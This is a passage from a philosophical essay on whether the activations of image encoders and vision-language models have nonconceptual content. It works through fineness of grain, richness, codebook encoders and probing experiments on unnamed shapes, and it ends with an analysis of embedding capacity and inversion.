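These arguments are about people, and applying them to activations is a further step. The common half-precision format stores each activation in 16 bits, which allow only 15,360 values from 0 up to but not including 1. Activations stored this way do not vary continuously, so continuity cannot show that they are too fine-grained for any set of concepts to match.

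These values get closer together towards 0, with 1,024 between 0.5 and 1, another 1,024 between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. In the hue network, where the hidden unit's activation is the hue divided by 360, neighbouring values are about 0.18 degrees apart near a hue of 190 degrees and about 0.0055 degrees apart near a hue of 10 degrees. This difference comes entirely from the number format, so it would be absurd to conclude that the network represents reds 32 times more finely than blues.

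The camera also limits how many values the unit can take. Most digital photographs record red, green and blue on scales from 0 to 255. For the purest, brightest colours, one of the three is at 255, another is at 0 and the third varies, which allows 6 × 255 = 1,530 hues. If the unit receives only these colours, it can take at most 1,530 values, even if its format allows more.

The differences that the system can use matter more. The input to a fixed network varies with flickering light and errors in the camera's sensor. Suppose this makes the activation for a given hue vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 3.6 degrees. If we count two levels as distinct when they are at least two standard deviations apart, the unit has about 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 usable levels. The network has six colour words, so each covers about eight levels.

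The table shows how often a system that compared one reading of each patch would correctly pick the one with the higher hue.

| Hues of the two patches | Difference in standard deviations | Correct comparisons | Network's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 degrees | 0.6 | 65% | "red", "red" |
| 10 and 17 degrees | 1.9 | 92% | "red", "red" |
| 10 and 25 degrees | 4.2 | 99.8% | "red", "red" |
| 55 and 65 degrees | 2.8 | 98% | "red", "yellow" |

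The figure of 50 depends on how far apart we require levels to be. If we required four standard deviations between levels, there would be only 25. If ten units tracked the same hue with independent noise, averaging them would reduce the noise to about 0.003 and allow about 158 levels. We therefore can't determine a network's fineness of grain from its number format or from any single unit. Fineness of grain also depends on what the rest of the system does with the activations.

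The hue network as built has no part that compares patches. It uses its activation only to choose among six words, so many of the 50 levels lead to the same answer. Suppose engineers add a component that receives readings of two patches and reports whether their hues match. The system could then use differences between hues it calls by the same name, which would put it in roughly the position of Evans's perceiver.

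Mandik replies that two shades might produce the same experience when people see them separately. This is easier to check in this system than in a person, because researchers can record the activations for each patch on its own. Hues of 10 and 25 degrees give averages of 0.028 and 0.069 whether or not the other patch is present, so if the system failed to match a patch after a delay, we would look for the fault in its memory. In a vision transformer, however, attention could let a neighbouring colour change the vector for the patch beside it.

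A conceptualist could also ask for 50 words, one for each level. This is possible because the number of levels is finite, and a language model that can write "a hue of 17 degrees" already has more than enough descriptions. But as with the 360 words considered earlier, adding words wouldn't show that the activations depend on them.

### Image encoders that output codes

Some image encoders output whole numbers instead of continuous vectors. Such an encoder computes a vector for each patch of the image, finds the most similar entry in a list learned during training, called a codebook, and outputs only that entry's number. With a codebook of 8,192 entries, each patch becomes one of 8,192 symbols, which a language model can process much as it processes words.

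The argument from fineness of grain still counts against conceptualism, even though the picture now reaches the language model in something like a vocabulary. The argument requires only that there be more distinguishable states than concepts, whether or not those states are continuous. If 50 of the codes stand for plain patches of 50 different hues, and the system has six colour words, the mismatch is the same as before.

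Codes weaken the connection between fine grain and analog content. An encoder might assign code 12 to a hue of 10 degrees and code 4,907 to a hue of 17 degrees, with later layers not responding to any order among the codes. It could distinguish as many hues as the noisy hidden unit does without being analog in Maley's sense.

They also remove the gap between discrimination and memory that Kelly and Raffman rely on. If hues of 10 and 12 degrees share a code, the language model can't tell them apart even when they are side by side. It can still tell hues of 10 and 17 degrees apart an hour later if they have different codes and it has kept both numbers.

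Having a discrete code comes close to having a concept as Connolly defines it in *Does Perception Outstrip Our Concepts in Fineness of Grain?* Someone has the concept *sepia*, on his definition, if she can consistently classify sepia things as sepia in ideal conditions. Being able to tell them from other things is not enough. He accepts that some machines have concepts in this sense. He also argues that people have a precise concept of every shade they see, because the visual system classifies each shade before they are conscious of it.

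Part of his evidence is a patient with brain damage who neglected the left side of her visual field. Researchers showed her drawings of two green houses, one with red flames on the side she neglected. She said the houses were the same, but reliably chose to live in the one that wasn't burning. Her visual system must have used information about the flames, but it may only have registered a difference between the drawings, without sorting the flames' colour into a precise type.

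An encoder with a codebook sorts patches into types, but these types usually don't correspond to shades. A plain patch of a certain red may get one code, while a patch of the same red with an edge running through it gets another. Each code reflects everything the encoder detects in the patch, so no single code consistently picks out that red. To have a concept of the shade by Connolly's definition, the system would have to group all the codes for patches of that red, and learning to do this might be as hard as learning a word for the shade.

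### Pointing to a stored image

A vision-language model may be better placed than a person to have demonstrative concepts, because it can reuse its original representation of an image. During a conversation, it typically stores vectors for each image in its context and uses them to produce its next word. Suppose a user shows it a photograph of a paint sample, talks about something else for twenty minutes, and then shows it a wall and asks, "Is it that shade?" The vectors for the sample are still identical to those the model computed when it first processed the photograph.

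The model retrieves these vectors through attention. It scores each stored vector for its relevance to the word being processed, turns the scores into weights with an exponential formula like the one CLIP uses for its probabilities, and takes the weighted average. Suppose one of 196 patches shows the sample, with a hue of 10 degrees, and the other 195 show a background of 25 degrees. If the sample's patch scores 10 and the others score 1 each, it gets a weight of 0.98, and the average hue is about 10.4 degrees. If it scores only 5, its weight falls to 0.22, and the average is about 21.7 degrees. The model would then be comparing the wall with a colour closer to the background than to the sample. Real models use many such averages in each layer, but they can still recall a hue inaccurately even if it was stored perfectly.

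Raffman's evidence nevertheless doesn't carry over to such a model. People lose fine differences between colours within seconds, whereas a model whose attention picks out the right patch can compare the wall with the sample as precisely as if both were in the same picture. Its memory becomes coarser only if the image in its context is replaced, for instance to save space, with a written note such as "the user showed a red paint sample". Kelly's argument would then apply to the model much as it does to people.

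This gives the conceptualist a system that can re-identify a shade it has no name for. McDowell might still object that the model isn't remembering the shade, and is more like someone who carries the paint chip in her pocket. That comparison seems to me to misdescribe what is stored. The vector would survive if the paint were destroyed, and a faulty camera could make it misrepresent the paint's colour, whereas a chip can't misrepresent its own colour. So the stored vector seems to allow the distance McDowell requires.

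However, the stored vector also strengthens Heck's objection. The model can think "that shade", if it can think at all, only because the encoder has already represented the shade. Brewer's reply is implausible here, because the encoder would produce the same vector with no language model attached, so being in that state can't consist in using a concept that only the language model could supply. He could still apply his view to the language model's later states, which do depend on how it processes the phrase "that shade". At best, then, the conceptualist can say that each encoder activation the model can pick out has a matching concept, but not that the activation depends on that concept.

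Attending to a stored vector is also probably not enough for using a concept. Attention operates in every layer of a vision transformer, including encoders that nobody would credit with thoughts. Using the vector to check whether a wall matches a sample may be no more sophisticated than holding a paint chip against the wall.

A better test would be a harder version of the factory puzzle, in which a system had to reason about an exact hue. Researchers could show the model two samples that it calls by the same name and tell it that only paint of the first shade contains lead. They could then show it a photograph of a nursery and ask which toys are safe, whether nothing in the room contains lead, and what would follow if the two labels had been swapped. To check that it was relying on the stored images, they could replace them with the words "a red sample" and see whether its answers fell to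 chance. If the model passed with many pairs of shades, there would be a good case for saying that it had demonstrative concepts of them. (Whether present models can use visual differences that they can't name is a question for experiments with nameable and unnameable shapes.)

### From fine grain to structure

Heck grants that the usual argument supports at most the state view, but suggested in 2007 that Evans's point was that perception represents colour in a different way from thought, not that we run out of concepts. We think of the sky and the sea as both blue, but each always looks a particular shade of blue, and the two shades differ. Heck suspects that the two experiences have no common part that corresponds to the concept *blue*. In Heck's terms, perception represents the exact shade explicitly and the fact that it is blue only implicitly, as something the perceiver can work out.

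The hue network fits this description well. Its activations for hues of 10 and 25 degrees are two different numbers, and no shared feature marks both patches as red until the network scores its words. An encoder trained on captions may instead have a direction along which all reds score about equally high. It would then represent redness explicitly, perhaps alongside the exact shade. A probe's success at separating red patches from others doesn't show which kind of network we have, because a simple cut-off on the hue unit's activation would separate them too.

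Specificity alone doesn't show that the content is nonconceptual, and Heck treats it only as a clue that perceptions might fail the generality constraint. In Heck's hypothetical example, we can see that two neighbouring points on a wall are the same colour, but can't see, without stopping to work it out, that two distant points are. Someone could then perceive that *a* matches *b* and that *b* matches *c*, but not that *a* matches *c*. If the contents of beliefs are structured because their parts recombine freely, perceptions like these would have contents of a different kind.

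Duhau (2009), in *Conceptuality and Generality*, argues that, on every plausible reading of the constraint, the claim that thoughts satisfy it and perceptions don't is either false or trivial. She also points out that Heck's examples may show only that we sometimes fail to perceive a match, not that we are unable to. Heck admits having no experimental evidence, so this is a fair objection to the argument about people.

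In some networks, the wiring partly determines what a layer can represent. In a convolutional network, an older design for processing images, each unit in the first layer typically receives only a small square of pixels, such as three by three. A unit could represent that the colour is uniform across its square. But no unit in that layer receives pixels from opposite corners of the picture, so the layer can't represent that those corners match. Later layers combine information from larger areas and may be able to. A vision transformer doesn't have this limitation, because attention can connect any two patches of the image, starting in the first layer.

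The limitation is independent of fineness of grain. Engineers could round every activation in the convolutional layer to one of two values, for "uniform" and "not uniform", and the layer would still be unable to compare distant points. Conversely, a program could have 15,360 names for hues, combine each name with any object, and use the results in inference. It would represent hue very finely and easily meet the generality constraint. If Heck is right about structure, then of these two, only the coarse layer has nonconceptual content.

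## What vision-language models encode but cannot name

Whether any present-day system represents things it has no concepts of is partly an empirical question. A test needs evidence that the system's activations represent some visual detail and that the system has no concept of that detail. In the closest experiments so far, researchers ask a vision-language model about a picture and also probe its activations for the answer. When the probe is more accurate than the model's answers, the activations carry information that the answers don't reflect.

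### Right activations, wrong answers

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) joined one language model to each of four image encoders and tested each combination on six visual tasks. In one task, the model is shown a photograph with a point labelled REF, say on an animal's left leg, and a second photograph with four points labelled A to D. It has to choose the point that corresponds to REF. They also did the task without the language model, by choosing the point whose patch embedding was most similar to REF's, and gave the model the same questions with a blank image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with DINOv2 as the encoder.

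| Task | Chance | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match points in two pictures of one scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Say which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match parts that have the same use | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Match artistic styles | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
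| Find the odd object out | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The whole model did little better with the picture than without it, and on two tasks it did worse. Similar tests on the language model's activations worked in most of its layers, so the visual information had reached it. Training on 5,000 examples per task usually helped more when it adjusted the language model than when it adjusted the encoder or the connecting network. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved several models' accuracy without further training by masking parts of the image so that the relevant regions stood out.

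In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations with its answers, question by question. They probed the value vectors, which attention averages when the language model retrieves information from a picture. On questions about which of two paintings matched a third in style, probing the value vectors gave the right answer while the model gave the wrong one 33.3% of the time. The reverse happened 6.0% of the time.

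Some of this is luck, because the model got 46.2% of the style questions wrong, and a coin toss would be right on half of those, or 23.1% of all the style questions. On matching object parts, the vectors were right and the model wrong in only 7.5% of cases, whereas random guesses would have been right where the model was wrong in about 16%. The vectors and the model apparently made many of the same mistakes on that task, so its results give little evidence of hidden knowledge.

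A probe can also be more accurate than a system's answers when the system has the relevant concept. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on LLaVA-NEXT's encoder that identified dogs' breeds with 90.4% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right only 31.0% of the time. Language models generally learn a good deal about dog breeds from text, so this one probably had the concepts, at least by the inferential standard, and failed to apply them to the photographs. Chandhok and colleagues point out that only 0.17% of the examples used to train such models to produce text about images concerned dog breeds. A better test of the state claim would use details for which the system has no concept.

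### Parts, shapes and faces without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, came closer to this by using the REF task with three kinds of items, some with names and some without:

- **Object parts.** The researchers sorted points in real photographs by hand. A bicycle's pedal has a familiar name, for example, while the junction between its handlebars and stem does not.
- **Shapes.** The named shapes were ten common ones, such as stars and circles. The unnamed ones were "squiggles", which a program drew as smooth curves through random points.
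- **Faces.** The known faces belonged to celebrities the model could identify, and the unknown ones to computer-generated people. An image generator made four pictures of each person with different poses, lighting and clothes.

The model answered either immediately or after reasoning in writing. For the probe, the researchers took the activations for a small square around each point and chose the option whose activations were most similar to those for REF, using whichever layer of the language model worked best. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3VL.

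| Items | 2B, at once | 2B, after reasoning | 2B, probe | 8B, at once | 8B, after reasoning | 8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 36.6 | 57.4 | 68.7 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed parts | 32.4 | 42.2 | 60.2 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Known faces | 77.1 | 59.2 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
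| Unknown faces | 41.1 | 37.4 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

On squiggles, the smaller model's immediate answers were right 29.0% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the probe was right 74.2% of the time. Written reasoning greatly improved the model's answers on common shapes, because it could name the shape at REF and look for another with the same name. On squiggles, written reasoning often made the answers worse. In one case the smaller model described the squiggle at REF as having a "roof-like" top, found a similar top in one of the options, and chose wrongly.

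Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on comparing names and do badly when there are none. But the probe also did worse on unnamed items, so part of the difference may come from the activations themselves. A better measure is therefore how far the model's best answers fall short of the probe. For the 8B model, the shortfall was 3.3 points on named parts and 13.7 on unnamed ones, but it was nearly the same for known faces (7.6) and unknown ones (8.4).

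Two of the weakest models did not fit the pattern on object parts. InternVL3.5-2B scored 22.8 points below the probe on named parts and 17.4 below on unnamed ones, while Gemma-3-4B scored 12.3 and 8.4 below. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that these models were too poor at the task to benefit from names. This is plausible, since both were close to guessing when they answered immediately, but it means that the explanation in terms of names applies only to sufficiently capable models.

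### The logit lens

Shahgir and colleagues used the logit lens to look for names inside the models. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020. A language model's final step is to compare its last activation vector *h* with a stored vector *w* for each token in its vocabulary. The token's score is the product *w·h*, and the highest-scoring token is the model's most likely next word. The logit lens applies this final step to an activation vector from an earlier layer, which in effect finds the word closest to that vector.

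For a patch showing a star, the lens returned unrelated words such as "and" through roughly the first 30 layers of Gemma3-12B. It returned "triangle" and "pointed" around layers 31 to 33, and "star" by about layer 34. At a later layer it returned "five", presumably for the number of points. For a patch showing one squiggle, the lens returned "legs".

The researchers then measured how much the words for two items differed. They divided the number of shared words by the number of different words across both items, and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose the words for one item are "star", "five" and "polygon", and those for another are "circle", "round" and "polygon". The items share one word out of five, so the distance is 0.8. Two squiggles that both have "lines" and "polygon" but differ in their third word share two out of four, so their distance is 0.5. In Gemma3-12B and Qwen3VL-8B, named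 shapes and faces had larger distances than unnamed ones from layer 4 onwards.

This is good evidence that the models connect a picture of a star with the word "star" before they answer, but we can learn much less from it about squiggles. Every vector has a closest word, even if that word is far away, so the result "legs" doesn't show that the model represented legs. A lack of suitable words also wouldn't show that the model failed to represent the shape.

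The lens can also miss details that the model can name. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) note that it mostly returns the name of the object. They instead ask the language model a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and approximate how the answer depends on the image's activations. In tests with four possible colours, this method was right 72.5% of the time, while an ordinary linear probe trained on a few examples was right 55.0% of the time. The model's own answers were right 90.0% of the time. A low probe score may therefore reflect a weak probe rather than missing information.

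### Teaching names and teaching matching

If models do badly on squiggles because squiggles have no names, teaching the models names for them should help. Shahgir and colleagues trained two small models to name squiggles, using the names of ordinary objects, people's names or random strings. The training used single images with at most two shapes, so the models never practiced comparing two pictures. In a second experiment, they trained the models on the matching task itself, with 1,000 pairs of images and no names, and tested them on new squiggles. The table shows the percentage of correct immediate answers on squiggles.

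| Training | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| People's names, such as "Mary" | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Names of objects, such as "anchor" | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| Matching, tested on new squiggles | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| *Probe before any training* | *74.2* | *91.7* |

All three sets of names helped both models. When the trained Qwen model reasoned in writing, it called REF a stack of bricks and chose the option it also called a stack of bricks.

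With object names, Qwen did better after training than the probe had done before it, so either the probe had missed some of the information or the training had changed the activations. The names may therefore have done more than give the model access to information it already had. When Shahgir and colleagues repeated the probe after the training, its accuracy had gone up. In Qwen it rose in every layer. In Gemma it fell sharply after layer 4 and recovered at layer 19, as it did for common shapes.

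Learning the names therefore seems to have changed how the models represented the squiggles. This weakens the experiment's support for the state claim, because the trained model may succeed by using a new state that depends on the name. The earlier state still required no name, but the experiment doesn't show that the model only needed a name to use that state.

Words that come before an image can affect its activations even without training. Liu and colleagues found that putting the name of the pictured object first raised the value vectors' score for matching object parts from 46.1 to 46.5, and that a wrong name lowered it to 44.9. These effects are small, but *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer one. When a text described the task first, a linear probe could predict from an object's activations whether the text referred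 to that object, but without such a text it did no better than chance. These changes occur in the language model's layers, so they don't show that the encoder's activations depend on words.

The matching experiment is better evidence that fine visual detail can guide answers without a label. The test squiggles were new, so the model had no learned names for them. The logit lens also showed less distinct words in the Qwen model trained on matching than in the one trained with object names, even though the matching-trained model was more accurate. The skill carried over to mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. Qwen matched 99.0% of the simplest mazes and 62.8% of the most complex. A conceptualist could say the trained model has a demonstrative concept of each squiggle ("that shape"), but the encoder would still have to represent the shape first.

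The training also improved performance on the other kinds of items, but the gains were less concentrated on unnamed items than we might expect. Qwen's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 60.4% on unknown faces and from 77.1% to 89.8% on known ones. It rose by 15.7 points on object parts with names, but by only 5.7 points on parts without them. If the training had taught purely visual comparison, accuracy should have risen about as much on unnamed parts as on named ones. Perhaps the training also made the model better at finding REF and the four options, which would help most on items it could already name.

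### Is the missing name to blame?

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) challenges the explanation in terms of names. In Zhang's version of the shape task, the correct option was an exact copy of the shape at REF, moved elsewhere. A probe that compares the two regions can succeed by matching pixels, and such probes were nearly perfect on the encoder's output. The same match could be made on the raw photographs, so a high score on exact copies doesn't show that the activations represent a shape. This objection doesn't apply to faces or object parts, where the two pictures differ.

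Region probes have another advantage because the researcher selects the regions they read, while the model has to find REF and the options itself. Zhang therefore also probed the activations at the position where the model produces its answer. On squiggles, this probe was 64% accurate for Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model's own answers were 41% accurate. For the 2B model, the probe was 36% accurate and the answers were 31% accurate.

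These gaps were almost the same for common shapes, differing by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 2.8 for the 2B model, although names made the task easier for both the models and the probes. The 2B model, the smallest, is a partial exception. After Zhang corrected for the models' preferences for certain answer letters, its gap was 6.0 points on squiggles and zero on common shapes, so names may matter more in that model.

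Zhang also tested whether the models used the information that the probes detected. Removing or amplifying the signal at the answer position changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the models apparently did not use it there. But when Zhang blocked attention from the second image to the first in 32 of the 8B model's attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention), accuracy on squiggles fell by 15.2 points, from 41% to about 26%, barely above chance.

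This may be the most direct evidence for the state claim so far. The model's limited success on squiggles depended on comparing the two images, and the model presumably had no concept of each squiggle. Because the shapes were exact copies, the heads might have been matching small pieces of line rather than whole shapes. But the model is unlikely to have a concept for each of those pieces either.

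On object parts, the models failed at an earlier stage. The probe on the image activations scored 14 to 26 points higher than the probe at the answer position, so some of the information needed for matching never reached that position. Training only the heads that compare images, which contain 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points without teaching the model any names.

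*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, October 2026) gives another explanation of why visual information fails to reach answers. It argues that encoders and language models organise their representations too differently for a linear map to translate between them. In one example, an image encoder gives two street scenes a similarity of 0.96, while their captions have a similarity of only 0.44. The paper also tests analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models put the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%. On this account, a vision-language model can fail to recognise something that its encoder and its language model both encode, if it was missing from their joint training. That would fit the results on dog breeds.

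Gideoni and colleagues trace this difference in organisation to pictures and texts carrying different information. As Speaks pointed out about perception and belief, different information need not mean a different kind of content, so the difference in organisation need not support the content view.

The language model can also do some of the visual processing itself. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied how well the logit lens recovers the names of animal and human body parts, such as a cat's ear, from the image patches that show them. When they blocked attention between those patches and the rest of the image in both the encoder and the language model, the right words dropped far down the logit lens's ranking. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model largely made up for the loss. So a visual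 detail that a probe finds in the language model's layers may not have come from the encoder, and the language model's concepts may have helped produce it.

Models seem to be weak at the reverse process, going from words to image-like states. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) gave models programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line and asked them to count the shapes. Models trained on images did no better than their text-only counterparts, although they did much better when they could see the drawing. Probes also detected no more visual structure in their activations for the text than in those of the text-only models. Performance improved when the researchers trained a model to produce, from the program, the activations it would have had for the drawing. On Shea's view, a concept is a label that gives access to sensory information, but training on images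 did not by itself give these models that access for shapes described in words.

### Small models and frontier models

These experiments probed only models that are small by current standards, and the gap between activations and answers tends to narrow as the language model grows. On squiggles, Qwen3VL's shortfall fell from 45.2 points at 2B parameters to 29.0 at 8B, and Zhang found that the gap shrank again between 8B and 32B. The 34B version of LLaVA-NEXT identified 49.4% of dog breeds, up from 31.0% for the 7B version, while the probe on its encoder stayed at about 90%. But Zhang found no such trend on real photographs, and Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch they describe to persist at any scale.

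There seems to be no published test of this kind on a current frontier model. Probing requires access to activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) showed that leading commercial models, including GPT-4o, failed at simple tasks such as judging whether two circles overlap, but it tested those models only through their answers. The probes were run on the encoders of two small open models, where they solved the circle task with at least 99.47% accuracy. Frontier models have improved a lot since then, and we don't know whether they still represent details they can't report.

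### Measurements before and after naming

None of these experiments shows that the activations have a different kind of content from beliefs. Suppose Qwen3VL-8B represents a squiggle's exact form without having a concept of it. On the Russellian model, someone who had studied the curve could still have a belief with the same content, much like the colour expert and her shade. The probe scores could also be the same whatever kind of content the activations have.

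A naming experiment could give better evidence for the state claim if it left the image's activations unchanged. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) found that vision-language models can learn made-up names for new objects from examples in the prompt, but do so less well when the objects conflict with their prior knowledge. In most such models, attention runs only from later tokens to earlier ones, so a name that came after the picture of a squiggle couldn't alter the picture's activations. Any improvement in matching the squiggle would then come from a new use of the same state, which the model was already in before it had the name.

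Researchers would also need to check that the model had learned more than a response. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) use a test that could be adapted for this in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* When a model fails a question about a picture, such as "What year was this actor born?", they ask it again with the actor's name. If the model then succeeds, it had learned the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture. Similarly, researchers could give a model several facts about "dax" shapes, then ask some questions that use the word and others that only show the squiggle. If the model could reason from the word but not from the picture, it would have something like a concept that it couldn't yet apply to pictures.

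The measurement bears on the content claim only if it detects a change in how the activations represent shapes. Researchers could extend Beck's test for analog content by having a program turn one squiggle into another in ten equal steps, then measuring how well the model tells each shape from the next. Suppose it is right about 70% of the time at every step. The researchers then teach it one name for the first five shapes and another for the rest, and test it again. If it is now right 95% of the time at the boundary between the names and 55% elsewhere, its content has gone from analog to digital by Beck's standard. A second copy of the model, trained for just as long to name unrelated shapes, would show whether the change came from these names or from training in general.

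We should also run the same probe on every layer, before and after the naming. If all the layers changed, a categorical representation would have replaced the gradual one. If only the later layers changed, the model would have both, and we could compare how it uses each.

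## Richness: does an embedding hold more than a description?

The squiggle experiments test how precisely a model represents one shape. Perception may also go beyond thought by taking in many things at once. A woman who looks at a blank red wall and sees its exact shade has a fine-grained experience, but not a rich one. If she then glances across a market with 40 awnings, too briefly to see more than the rough colour of each, her experience is rich but coarse.

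We can compare the two in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. If the wall could have any of 50 distinguishable hues, its hue takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits to specify. If each of the 40 awnings could have any of six colours, their colours take 40 × log₂ 6 ≈ 103 bits. The awnings therefore take about 18 times as many bits as the wall, even though she has a word for every colour she sees at the market.

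### Seeing more letters than one can name

Michael Tye treats richness separately from fineness of grain in *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain* (2006). The argument from richness is that someone can take in a whole scene at a glance but apply only a few concepts at a time, so her experience can't depend on her applying a concept to each thing it represents.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People tended to say they had seen all the letters, but they could name only about four. In another version, a tone sounded just after the letters disappeared, and its pitch indicated which row to report. People could then name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, they must have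 briefly retained about three letters from every row, or nine in all. This advantage disappeared within about a second.

Ned Block used these results in 2007, along with a 2003 experiment by Rogier Landman and colleagues, to argue that conscious experience has a larger capacity than the working memory we use to report it. In the 2003 experiment, people saw eight rectangles, each horizontal or vertical. The display went blank and then came back, sometimes with one rectangle turned. People could keep track of about four rectangles if a cue showing which one to check came only when the display returned, and six or seven if it came during the blank interval. Block's 2007 argument was about consciousness and access rather than concepts, but he later defended the view that perception is nonconceptual in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023).

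Critics reply that people see less than they think. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider (2009) put rotated and mirror-reversed letters in the rows that people did not have to report. People often didn't notice and believed they had seen ordinary letters. Perhaps they saw only fragments in those rows, and their expectations filled in the rest. Ian Phillips also suggests that the tone may affect what people experience, since it comes so soon after the letters. In that case, they need not have consciously experienced all nine letters.

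These replies cast much more doubt on rich consciousness than on rich representation. People could name three letters from whichever row the tone indicated, so their visual systems must have kept fairly specific information about every row. For a neural network, which may not be conscious at all, the part of the argument about representation is what matters.

The step from richness to nonconceptual content is weaker, and Philippe Chuard disputes it in *The Riches of Experience* (2007). Sperling's participants had a concept of every letter in the display, although they couldn't use 12 concepts at once, so the experiment doesn't support the state claim as Heck defines it. It might support Schmidt's version, which concerns the concepts a person exercises, but a conceptualist could say that participants briefly applied a concept to each letter and forgot most of the letters before they could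 answer. The experiment supports the content view even less, because nine letters carry more information than four but not a different kind of information. Speaks made the same point about Heck's thousand words.

### Counting bits

One can make a similar argument about embeddings. An embedding of 1,024 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 16,384 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next. A caption can carry at most the number of bits needed to pick each of its words from the whole vocabulary.

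| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100-word caption in ordinary English | 600 characters × 1 bit | 600 |
| 100 words picked freely from a list of 50,000 | 100 × log₂ 50,000 | 1,561 |
| One image embedding | 1,024 numbers × 16 bits | 16,384 |
| Photograph of 224 by 224 pixels | 50,176 pixels × 24 bits | 1,204,224 |
| Embeddings of the photograph's 196 patches | 196 × 16,384 | 3,211,264 |

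An embedding can hold more than a short description, but a long enough description can match it. The image embedding has room for at least ten times as much information as the caption, but about 1,050 freely chosen words would also take 16,384 bits to specify. Someone could even write out the embedding's numbers in words.

In the last row of the table, the patch embeddings have more than twice the capacity of the photograph, but they can't carry more information about the scene than the pixels do, because the encoder computes them from the photograph alone. Much of that capacity is also taken up by differences smaller than the noise. And measuring richness only in bits would make the photograph's content richer than the embedding's, although a file of pixel values doesn't represent the scene as containing a market or even a surface.

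Information that researchers can read from activations may also not count as content. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis appeared to find brain activity related to human emotions in a dead salmon, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. A random network can preserve much information about its input, but training has not given its activations a function, so they represent nothing on theories that tie content to function. Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy is therefore a useful check. For information to count as content, the rest of the system must also be able to use it.

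### Rebuilding a text from its embedding

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), by John Morris and colleagues, was an early demonstration of how much information a text embedding can hold. Their program guesses a text from its embedding, embeds the guess with the same encoder, and uses the difference between the two vectors to improve the guess. After many rounds, it recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly, but did much worse on longer texts.

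This is less surprising when we count bits. If the encoder's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, specifying a text of 32 tokens takes at most about 480 bits. Each of the encoder's vectors has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number, so the text needs only about 4 per cent of the bits in a vector.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) extends the result to activations inside language models. It proves that, under standard assumptions, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activation at the last token. In that sense, the activation determines the entire prompt. But a good digital fingerprint of a file also differs from the fingerprint of practically every other file, and nobody would say that it represents what the file is about. Whether an activation represents the information in a prompt depends on how easily something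 can recover that information from it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues measured this more directly in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from the activations that text produced in Llama 3.1 8B. They then gave the rebuilt text, which might contain mistakes, to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it about the country or athlete mentioned. When the rebuilding model had the activations for every token, Llama named the right currency 82 per cent of the time and the right sport 76 per cent of the time. When it had the activation for only one token, those figures fell to 23 and 47 per cent.

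Much of a text can therefore survive in a network's activations, especially when there is a vector for each token. But in all these studies a second program, the inverter, reconstructs the text. A search engine that uses embeddings compares vectors without running an inverter, and the information an inverter can recover may not help with that comparison.

### One vector or many

Embedding-based search turns each document and each query into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Suppose there are four documents, and each vector has two numbers and a length of 1, so the documents are four points on a circle. The two nearest to any query are always neighbours on the circle, so a search for the top two can return four of the six possible pairs, but never a pair on opposite sides. If each vector has a third number, the points can be spread over a sphere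 so that a search can return any of the six pairs.

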